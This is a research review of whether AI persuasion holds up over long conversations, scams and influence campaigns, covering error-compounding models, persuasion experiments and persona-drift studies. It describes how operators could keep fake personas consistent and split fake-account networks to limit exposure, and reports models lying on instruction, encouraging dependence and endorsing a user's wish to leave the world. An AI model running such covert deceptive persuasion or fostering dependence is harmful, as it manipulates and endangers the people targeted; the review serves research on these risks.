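# Sustained AI persuasion: whether errors accumulate in long conversations, scams and influence campaigns

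## Why long tasks accumulate errors and single messages do not

AI persuasion is the use of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to change what people believe or do. The simplest case is a single advertisement or reply in an argument. Sustained persuasion takes longer and has to stay consistent. For example, a chatbot argues with the same person over many exchanges, a fraudster's invented girlfriend writes every day for a month before money comes up, or a few hundred fake accounts promote one political position through an election season. The last of these is an influence operation, a coordinated and deceptive attempt to sway opinion that hides who is behind it. Covert forms of sustained persuasion mostly depend on a persona, an invented identity with a name, a history and a manner that a person or program has to keep up.

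One claim is that language models persuade well but are unreliable as agents, which are models set up to act over many steps with memory, tools or a schedule. The proposed reason is that an imperfect message can still work, while one wrong step in a long task can ruin the steps that follow. If this is right, AI could do harm through persuasion well before it is reliable enough for other kinds of long unsupervised work.

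*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument that agents accumulate errors over long tasks to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. He argued in 2023 that models that write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time are "doomed" on long outputs, because each token carries some risk of error and the risks multiply. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to an agent's steps: a system that errs on 1% of them should fail after about a hundred steps of a million-step task.

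A persuasive message has no single correct wording and no automatic test to pass. A clumsy phrase or a wrong date does damage only if the reader notices and minds. But this applies to one message read once, and it leaves open what happens when the same reader gets two hundred messages from the same invented person and can compare them.

### The basic model

When a mistake at any step can ruin a whole task, the chance of finishing the task falls as the number of steps grows. This is called error compounding. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For five hundred steps, it is less than 1%.

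In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that an agent with per-step accuracy p can complete a task of roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps at a chosen success rate s. For a 50% chance of success, an agent that is 90% accurate per step manages about 7 steps, one at 99% manages 69, and one at 99.9% manages 693. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single questions, but it lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long.

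The derivation holds only if every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened before, and the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only to give intuition, and their experiments contradict the first.

### How long a task agents now complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at a time when leading models had horizons of around 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours,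 with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human timings could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the true figure behind a 40-hour estimate could be as low as 17 hours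 or as high as 92.

The figures are lower for work that people actually give to AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures, which show that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, at a success rate of 80%. The extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times too high. Faisal gives the real-world lengths as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

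Part of the gap comes from the kind of task. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check most of the answers. METR points out that most jobs involve other people and have no score that an algorithm could compute, and that agents do worse on messier work. Persuasion is messy in this sense, which should make agents worse at it, but also means that no automatic check will mark their attempts as failures. METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is by the hours it takes a human, so a horizon of a week doesn't mean that an agent can keep up a conversation for a week. A week of small talk may involve nothing hard.

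### Errors that breed errors

Some models do worse on long tasks than a constant error rate would predict. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, kept every total correct through turn 15 in fewer than half of its attempts. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that share would not have dropped below half until turn 69.

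Models might get worse over a long task because the text in front of them grows longer, or because that text contains their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. With a fully correct history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error.

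Reasoning eliminated the effect. Qwen3 models that think through each turn before answering kept their accuracy steady at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Making models larger did not eliminate the effect, and telling them to check their work did not fully eliminate it. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the effect may have largely disappeared on tasks of this type, but it remains a problem for an operator who runs a cheap model with reasoning switched off. Removing the earlier turns from the model's view also worked, but a persuader needs those turns to keep its persona consistent. If the persona has mentioned a sister in Leeds, for example, later messages have to take her into account. A related worry is persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from its persona.

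### Errors that do not matter, and errors that somebody repairs

For other purposes the constant rate is too harsh. Arbuzov and colleagues object that the multiplication treats every token as equally important. In the studies they draw on, only some 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context: the factual claims, the logical turns, the references back to something said earlier. Syntax and the surrounding text settle the rest. They propose two error rates in place of one:

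P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower rate for the others. If nine of a hundred tokens are key, with a 1% error rate on those nine and practically none elsewhere, the chance of a correct result is 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, compared with 0.37 under the uniform model. The gain is even larger if k grows more slowly than the text, as they suspect. However, they have not fitted the formula to data, and they leave extending it from tokens to an agent's actions for future work.

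Independent evidence from whole tasks suggests that AI failures depend more on what a task contains than on how long it is. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of work carried the same risk, tasks of similar length should fail about equally often. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reports something similar across 228 tasks and 26 models. Between two and thirty minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, though beyond thirty minutes difficulty rose again.

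So errors cluster, and clustered errors can be worse than scattered ones. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on a puzzle in which two rows of checkers change places. At size 13, the puzzle takes 195 moves. Most moves caused almost no errors, but on a few, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time and made the same mistake across attempts. When each move was a separate request with no memory, the model could not recover from such a mistake. Looking eight moves ahead gave it a chance to notice that a sequence of moves would not lead to a solution, and o4-mini then solved the puzzle in 76% of runs. The paper also found a beneficial counterpart to self-conditioning in GPT-5.2, whose later moves were more likely to be right once its first move was right.

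Random errors can be almost entirely corrected. Meyerson and colleagues solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. Their system asks for each move several times and accepts an answer only when it leads every rival by a fixed number of votes. By their formula, a model that is right 99% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of making a million moves without error if the required lead is three votes, and about a 99% chance if it is four. The method needs one right answer for the votes to agree on, and a love letter has no single right version. An operator could still generate five drafts and discard any that leave out an earlier detail, such as the mention of a sister.

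People do much of the error correction in practice. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that large real-world tasks might succeed despite a few errors, and they chose their puzzle because a single error is enough to fail it.

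### The same arithmetic for a conversation

In a conversation, a turn is one message from the persuader and the reply to it. A fatal error is one that ends the effort, because the target leaves, reports it or stops believing. A recoverable error is one that the target overlooks or excuses, or that the persuader repairs, so that the effort goes on. Let e be the chance of an error in any turn, and f the share of errors that are fatal. The chance that a given turn ends the effort is e × f, and the chance of surviving n turns is

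(1 − ef)ⁿ

When f = 1, this is the same as the agent formula. The table below uses e = 0.05, or one slip in every twenty messages. The values of e and f here and below were chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured in real conversations.

| Share of errors that are fatal (f) | Survives 20 turns | Survives 200 turns | Survives 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
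| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

In every row, the persuader can expect to make ten errors over 200 turns if nothing stops the conversation first. The quality of the writing is also the same in every row, yet the chance that the conversation survives ranges from almost zero to very high. Most of the dispute about sustained persuasion is therefore about f, the share of errors that are fatal. But even when only one error in ten is fatal, a conversation of a thousand turns almost always fails, as the last column shows.

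An error is fatal only if the target notices it and no excuse or correction rescues it, so f is the product of those two probabilities. If the target notices 40% of errors and three-quarters of those are rescued, f is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1. If the target notices 20% and nine in ten of those are rescued, f is 0.02. A better model lowers e, while a good excuse or a lonelier, busier or more trusting target lowers f. Some experimental evidence suggests that people forgive an AI partner's mistakes in ordinary chat, but a stranger who chats for a research project gives people less reason for suspicion than one who asks for money.

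A single value of f also hides differences between people. Suppose half of all targets never leave over an error, and the other half leave after one error in five, on average. The average f is still 0.1, but 57% of conversations now reach turn 200 instead of 37%, because the forgiving half stays. Fraudsters can exploit this difference by writing to ten thousand people and continuing with those who still answer.

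It is harder to say whether f stays constant over a conversation. A target who has let one contradiction pass may take the next as confirmation that something is wrong. If each of ten errors has a 2% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving all ten is 82%. If the risk starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points with each error, that chance falls to 31%. This would be a kind of self-conditioning in the target, which using a reasoning model could not fix. Trust might equally well have the opposite effect, so that a person who has invested a month of affection explains away an error that would have ended things on the first day. Both effects are plausible, and they predict opposite results for long scams.

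The persuader also has some control over the number of turns. The conversation only has to survive until the payment or the vote. At f = 0.1, a scam that gets its money by turn 60 survives that long about three times in four.

### Separate attempts and linked ones

Scams and influence operations run many conversations at once, so it matters whether a failure in one affects the others. METR draws the same distinction for agents. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Likewise, sending opening messages to a thousand strangers is a one-message task done a thousand times, and a failed message loses only one stranger. A courtship of a thousand messages can't be divided this way, because each message has to fit the ones before it.

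Fake accounts can be exposed separately or together. If an operator runs 200 separate accounts, each with a 1% chance of discovery over some period, the operator loses two on average and carries on with the rest. In the most extreme case of linked exposure, the discovery of any one account leads investigators to all the others. The chance that all 200 escape notice is then 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the operator has about an 87% chance of losing everything. The average loss rises from two accounts to about 173, even though each account is no more likely to be discovered on its own.

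Real networks presumably lie in between. If the same 200 accounts were split into twenty groups of ten, and discovering one account exposed only the others in its group, the operator would have a nearly 10% chance of losing any given group. The operator would lose about 19 accounts on average, with almost no chance of losing the whole network.

Influence campaigns get little protection from readers who overlook mistakes. A reader may scroll past a fake account's odd phrasing, but the post stays up, and an investigator who searches for the same phrase months later can find every account that used it. An operator can reduce that risk by giving the accounts different wording and schedules and preventing contact between them. But the accounts then cannot repost or applaud one another, and many influence operations aim to look like a crowd.

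## Belief change measured across the turns of a conversation

Most experiments on AI persuasion ask people for their opinion once before a conversation and once after it. The difference shows whether the conversation persuaded them, but not which messages did so or whether some had the opposite effect. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked for an opinion after every message.

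PersuasionTrace is a website where people discuss a claim with a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5. Each participant first rates their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100. GPT-5 argues for the claim if the rating is 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. The participant rates the claim again after each of GPT-5's messages and once more at the end. Movement toward GPT-5's side counts as positive, even when that means a lower rating. The researchers limited GPT-5's messages to a few short sentences, and their instructions allowed it to lie.

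The study covers 255 completed conversations, each with a different person in the United States. Of these, 149 were fixed at four turns. In the other 106, participants discussed a decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and could continue for two to ten turns. GPT-5 shifted people's views in written conversations, in spoken ones and in those about personal decisions. In each case, views shifted more than in a comparison group that chatted about an unrelated topic, though that group had only nine people.

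### Early movement, then drift

The most detailed measurement of belief change within a dialogue comes from 84 four-turn conversations about one claim, "Social media are making people stupid." A clustering algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. The 44 people in one group hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position. The 40 in the other moved a long way toward it in the first turns, then partly drifted back and settled about 44 points closer than they began.

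A before-and-after survey of the same 84 people would have shown an average shift of about 23 points, which is far from the typical result in either group. It also would not have shown the early peak. Such a survey gives the same result for a persuader that gains 20 points steadily and one that gains 30 and then loses 10, though the second would have produced a larger shift if it had stopped sooner.

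The two groups may be less distinct than they sound. The researchers set the algorithm to find two groups, so it would have returned two however people behaved, and they acknowledge that the groups differ mostly in how much people's beliefs moved in total. Most of the 84 people agreed with the claim at the start, so GPT-5 mostly argued against it. Those who agreed most strongly were more likely to be in the group that moved, perhaps because they had more room to change. Asking people for a number after every message may itself lead them to settle on one.

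Longer conversations show a similar slowdown. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked how often people and the language models they were talking to changed their stance from one turn to the next. Both did so less often as the conversation went on, and from turn 21 onward they mostly held their positions. Someone who only wants to change an opinion therefore gains little from late turns, and each one brings another chance of a mistake. But a fraudster can't stop early, because the request for money comes late.

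Moore and colleagues also had a language model score GPT-5's messages for reasoning, emotion and appeals to the speaker's own credibility. In the 32 written conversations they analysed, only appeals to credibility were clearly linked to belief change, and more of them went with less change. They found the same in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. These are correlations, and the one from the 32 conversations is barely statistically significant. If the result holds up, it is a problem for anyone who uses an invented persona, such as a doctor or investor, because the persona is there largely to add credibility.

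### Conversation against a static message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared whole conversations with single messages in much larger experiments. It had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, though some participants instead read a 200-word model-written message. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 percentage points (41%) more than its written message did, and one with GPT-4.5 moved it 3.6 points (52%) more. These figures imply that a message moved opinion by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns on average.

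*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that interactive set-ups were more persuasive than one-off messages, after allowing for other differences between studies. Across the studies it pooled, language models were not consistently more or less persuasive than people.

The advantage of conversation seems to come mostly from how much information a model can fit into it. In the 2025 experiments, instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, ahead of instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point.

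*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

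That result matters for covert persuasion, because a persona on a messaging app can't send 300 words within a second without giving away that it is a machine. Participants rated the slower, briefer AI as more human. An operator who wants a model to pass for a person therefore gives up much of its persuasive advantage over people.

The effects fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. In the 2026 study, after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A campaign that wants an opinion to last until a vote half a year away would have to contact the same people again, with another chance to make a mistake each time.

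### What false claims cost the persuader

These experiments measure factual errors better than other kinds of mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, which they validated against professionals, to check 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations, and rated 81% of them accurate. The more persuasive set-ups were usually less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. These conversations still moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points.

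The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not increase. A model that produces more claims may simply get more of them wrong.

False claims did the persuader little harm in the 2026 study. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

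Errors of this kind were frequent but almost never fatal, in the survival formula's sense. A participant chatting about housing policy has no quick way to check a statistic, whereas someone who wants to know whether a new friend mentioned a sister last week can scroll up and look. The results for false statistics are therefore weak evidence of how often contradictions in a persona's story would be fatal.

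### Repeated encounters

False arguments are less persuasive when people can recognise the error. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people answer ten two-option quiz questions while a chat partner argued for one of the answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding, and was randomly assigned on each question to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so believing a false argument cost them money.

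Over the whole quiz, people followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders' advice 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead began at about 13 percentage points but fell by about one point with each question, which would leave about four by the tenth. The human persuaders did equally well throughout. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 began about seven points above the human level and lost 0.8 points per question, enough to remove its lead by the end.

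Almost all of the decline came on questions where the model argued for the wrong answer. Some people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, so they had probably recognized that the argument was false. Their compliance with Claude was 72.6% before this experience and 60.5% after it. The same experience with a human persuader made no measurable difference. The drop therefore looks like a loss of trust in the AI. If it had occurred because knowledgeable or stubborn people are more likely both to catch a false argument and to resist later ones, compliance with human persuaders should have fallen too.

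This is evidence that errors can accumulate in the target's mind, as they do in the text that a model continues. Claude lost its advantage once people became suspicious, but it was still about as persuasive as a human who hadn't been caught. However, the quiz gave people no way to get rid of their partner. Repetition may also have contributed to the decline. A language model counted far more instances of repeated phrasing and rhetorical patterns in the AI persuaders' messages than in the human ones.

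All ten questions came in one sitting, whereas in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults discussed one topic with the same model in four weekly sessions of ten turns. After each session, participants reported how far they had changed their minds. The dataset includes only people who finished all four sessions, as 814 of the 2,644 who registered did. Any analysis of it will therefore describe those who stayed and can't show why the others left.

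The longest test with people produced the smallest effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 American voters used a purpose-built assistant similar to ChatGPT in daily life. After four ordinary weeks, the assistant began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified assistant and had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about one percentage point, while the single conversation shifted it by 21 points.

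Weekly surveys showed no build-up of belief change over the eight weeks. One reason was that the assistant had few openings. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned. But users whose habits gave the assistant more openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as others, and their views shifted no more. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 when the assistant argued openly. The experiment therefore shows that brief hints have little cumulative effect, though repeated full-length arguments might still have one.

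Users who received the hidden arguments rated the assistant as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. They sent about as many messages during the study as everyone else, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. Without that payment, some of them might have stopped using the assistant.

### Simulated targets

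Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the target. Moore and colleagues built a more structured simulated person, whose beliefs form a Bayesian network (a set of statements linked by probabilities). In the example about social media, one belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. If it grows stronger, so does the belief that social media are making people stupid.

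A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into separate arguments and scores them. A helpful argument multiplies the odds of the belief it addresses by

1 + w × u

Here u is how clearly the argument supports the persuader's side, from 0 to 1, and w combines the argument's relevance with how strongly its rhetoric affects this particular target. An argument that backfires divides the odds by the corresponding amount. If w is 0.5 and u is 0.8, even odds become 1.4 to 1, so the belief rises from 50% to about 58%. If an equally strong argument backfires in the next message, the belief returns to 50%. Another language model call then writes the target's reply from the updated beliefs.

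In this model, the persuader can recover from any error. A good argument can make up for an earlier bad one, and no mistake can make the target leave, because every simulated dialogue runs for its full four turns. The model describes how a patient listener might weigh arguments, but it doesn't account for someone deciding that they are talking to a fraud.

The Bayesian simulated target behaved more plausibly than an ordinary language model told to play a person. Moore and colleagues tested both with a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. The ordinary simulated target moved more for this repetition than for GPT-5's arguments. In one case it moved by 89 points for the repetition and by less than one for the arguments. The Bayesian target moved less for the repetition, as a person presumably would. But when the researchers used the simulated targets to predict how particular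 people's beliefs would change, the Bayesian one was only marginally more accurate.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) used simulated people to study slightly longer debates. Five models each argued for six turns with a DeepSeek model, which played a person with a detailed profile and scored the persuasion after every turn. Stronger models' persuasion scores kept rising as the debate went on, while weaker models' scores levelled off earlier. Smaller models sometimes repeated their arguments, which lowered their scores for quality and for fit to the individual, but not always for persuasion.

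Evidence from real people gives reasons to doubt what these results suggest, that repetition does little harm to persuasion and that a capable model benefits from a longer conversation. Many participants in PersuasionTrace changed their beliefs early and then drifted back, even though GPT-5 is a strong model. Simulated people also don't get bored and stop replying, as real people can. Han and colleagues ran 50 conversations with five real people and matched them with simulated versions of the same five. The persuasion scores from the two sets had a correlation of only 0.45.

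The design of the simulated person can affect the success rate more than the persuader does. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) tested the same DeepSeek persuader on several sets of simulated people. The persuader succeeded 99% of the time on an older set and 20% on the paper's own set, which gives each character a personal history and counts only unconditional agreement as success. The rate fell to 5% when a Qwen model played the paper's characters and judged the results.

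### Short conversations with little at stake

The experiments with real people are better evidence, but most of their conversations ended within ten turns. Suppose a persuader makes an error in one message out of twenty, and one error in ten ends the persuasion attempt. It then has about a 95% chance of lasting ten turns. If only one error in fifty ends the attempt, the chance is about 99%. The two persuaders would be hard to distinguish in an experiment this short, even though their chances differ widely over hundreds of turns.

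Participants usually also knew they were in a study. Liu and colleagues warned their quiz takers that a partner's advice might not be helpful, and users in the eight-week experiment knew they might encounter persuasive material. Such a warning could make people more suspicious, but it could also make a strange message less alarming, since people expect odd things in experiments and have agreed to sit through them.

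An AI caught lying in these settings faces little consequence. A participant who spots the lie can lower a rating or ignore the next piece of advice, but has no savings to protect and no reason to warn anyone. The AI then starts again with a new participant who doesn't know about the lie.

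## Tests of whether a model keeps an assigned character

Operators usually set up a persona in the system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation starts and the other party never sees. The model may gradually depart from that character, which is called persona drift. If persona drift is common, the chance of an error rises from turn to turn, and short experiments understate how often errors occur in long conversations.

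### How researchers measure drift

The usual test asks the model the same probe questions at several points in a conversation and compares the answers. Li, Liu and colleagues developed an early version in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They had two chatbots talk to each other, then replaced one chatbot's message with a probe and had the other answer again, so the probe never became part of the conversation. They found drift within eight rounds in LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old.

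Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked simulated clients about their concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again during it. They measured drift as

1 − cos(E₀, Eₜ)

E₀ and Eₜ are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the first answer and the answer at turn t. The score is close to 0 when the two answers have the same meaning and rises as their meanings diverge.

Other researchers have raters score the persona's ordinary messages, or they read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

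### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to locate a chatbot's default character, the helpful "Assistant". They told three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each role and for the models' ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is the average for the ordinary answers minus the average for all the roles that a model fully played. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its default character.

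The researchers then had stronger models play users and talk to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had no assigned persona. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. In coding and writing help, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted much further. The pattern was the same for all three models and each of three simulated users.

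The drift depended more on the current subject than on the length of the conversation. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved it away from the Assistant, while technical questions and requests for practical instructions kept it close. A change of subject can therefore undo the drift, which would not happen if errors only accumulated. But users also respond to what the model has said, so a conversation can still escalate step by step.

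In one emotional conversation, Qwen told a simulated user who was withdrawing from other people, "I will be with you forever." In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. No one had told either model to encourage dependence. The developer of a companion app would have to treat both replies as dangerous failures, but a romance fraudster might want a model to give the first one.

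Lu and colleagues found a way to prevent much of this. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations h at selected layers of the model:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula raises any position below τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. When prompts assigned the model a harmful character, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. Capping requires access to the model's internals, and a fraudster with that access has no reason to apply the cap.

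None of the three models was a leading model or had been trained to reason before answering, and the users were simulated. How far current chatbots drift with real people in distress is therefore still uncertain.

### Leaving an assigned human character

A model that drifts from its default Assistant character fails in a different way from one that drops an assigned human persona. A fraudster wants the model to be far from the Assistant from the first message, and the scheme is at risk if the model returns to it. Lu and colleagues observed such a return when they told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. At first, Qwen consistently answered unethical questions. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, its activations moved back into the Assistant's range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts.

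*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep an assigned character over more than 100 turns. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott from *The Office* and the computer HAL 9000. In some dialogues the user asked about the character's life and tastes, and in others the user wanted help with tasks such as planning a trip. An AI judge scored each reply for knowledge of the character's background, for style and for staying in character. All three scores fell over time, and they fell further when the user wanted help with tasks. The models' answers on personality tests also became more like the ones they gave without a persona, and the models refused harmful requests more often as the dialogues went on.

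Both studies suggest that a model drifts back towards the Assistant when it gets practical requests. In a romance-baiting scam, the persona might therefore be less stable when the model explains how to open a trading account than during the earlier weeks of affection. However, neither study tested a scam, and the fictional characters also faded in conversations about themselves, though more slowly.

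A model can also show less of its character's behavior over a conversation while still describing the character correctly. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), five models played students with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 3,952 nine-turn conversations about either school or work. Every three turns, the model filled in a questionnaire about its character's symptoms, and three AI raters scored the symptoms visible in its recent messages. When models played students with strong symptoms in free conversation about school, their questionnaire answers hardly changed, but the raters' scores fell by 4 points on a 36-point scale.

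When the researchers replaced the conversation partner with nine fixed prompts about lectures, group work and homework, that decline shrank by 97%. The prompts kept giving the student chances to mention attention problems, so some of the apparent drift may have been an ordinary change of subject.

### When reminders help

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested remedies on similar students, played by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. They ran 1,200 conversations in which the student and a friend each sent 14 messages. Four AI judges rated the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54 after every fourth message. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over the conversation, a drop of nearly three-quarters.

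The short reminder was a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona. The full reminder repeated the whole description. The specific correction came from another model, which compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote an instruction about what to change. Fixed reminders came after messages 8, 16 and 24, while adaptive ones came whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its starting value.

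| Remedy | Timing | Average final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | Adaptive | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full reminder | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full reminder | Adaptive | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | Adaptive | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before intervening gave no overall advantage and didn't reduce the number of reminders. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. But the same list of symptoms guided both the specific correction and the judges' scores, so the model may have learned to mention what the judges were counting. The 87% may therefore overstate how well the correction worked.

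Leins and colleagues removed each reminder after a single reply. Scores barely changed over stretches of conversation that included a reminder, and fell by about five points over stretches without one (including the early decline before the first reminder). An operator could easily add the persona's description before every reply. The researchers did not test that, but using five fixed reminders instead of three helped only slightly.

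The decline was still under way when these conversations ended. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found instead that drift levels off. They had three older open-weight models play customers of a shop or an airline, and measured how far each model's predictions of the next word differed from those of GPT-4.1. They described the change in this difference, D, from one turn to the next as

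Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

If b is negative, a large difference tends to shrink, and D settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4, and reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it to 17.6. The fit alone is weak evidence, because an unusually high reading in noisy data is usually followed by a lower one, which also makes b negative.

Both results may be right. An airline agent keeps asking about the booking, which reminds the simulated customer of its goal, whereas the student's friend never restated the persona. Leins and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it. If it is correct, a target who often asks about the persona's job or family helps keep the persona stable.

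### Remembering the other person under pressure

A persuader also has to remember what the target has said. The PERSIST benchmark, from *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model keeps an accurate record of the user's preferences under social pressure. It does not test whether the model keeps its own character, although the paper also uses the term "persona drift".

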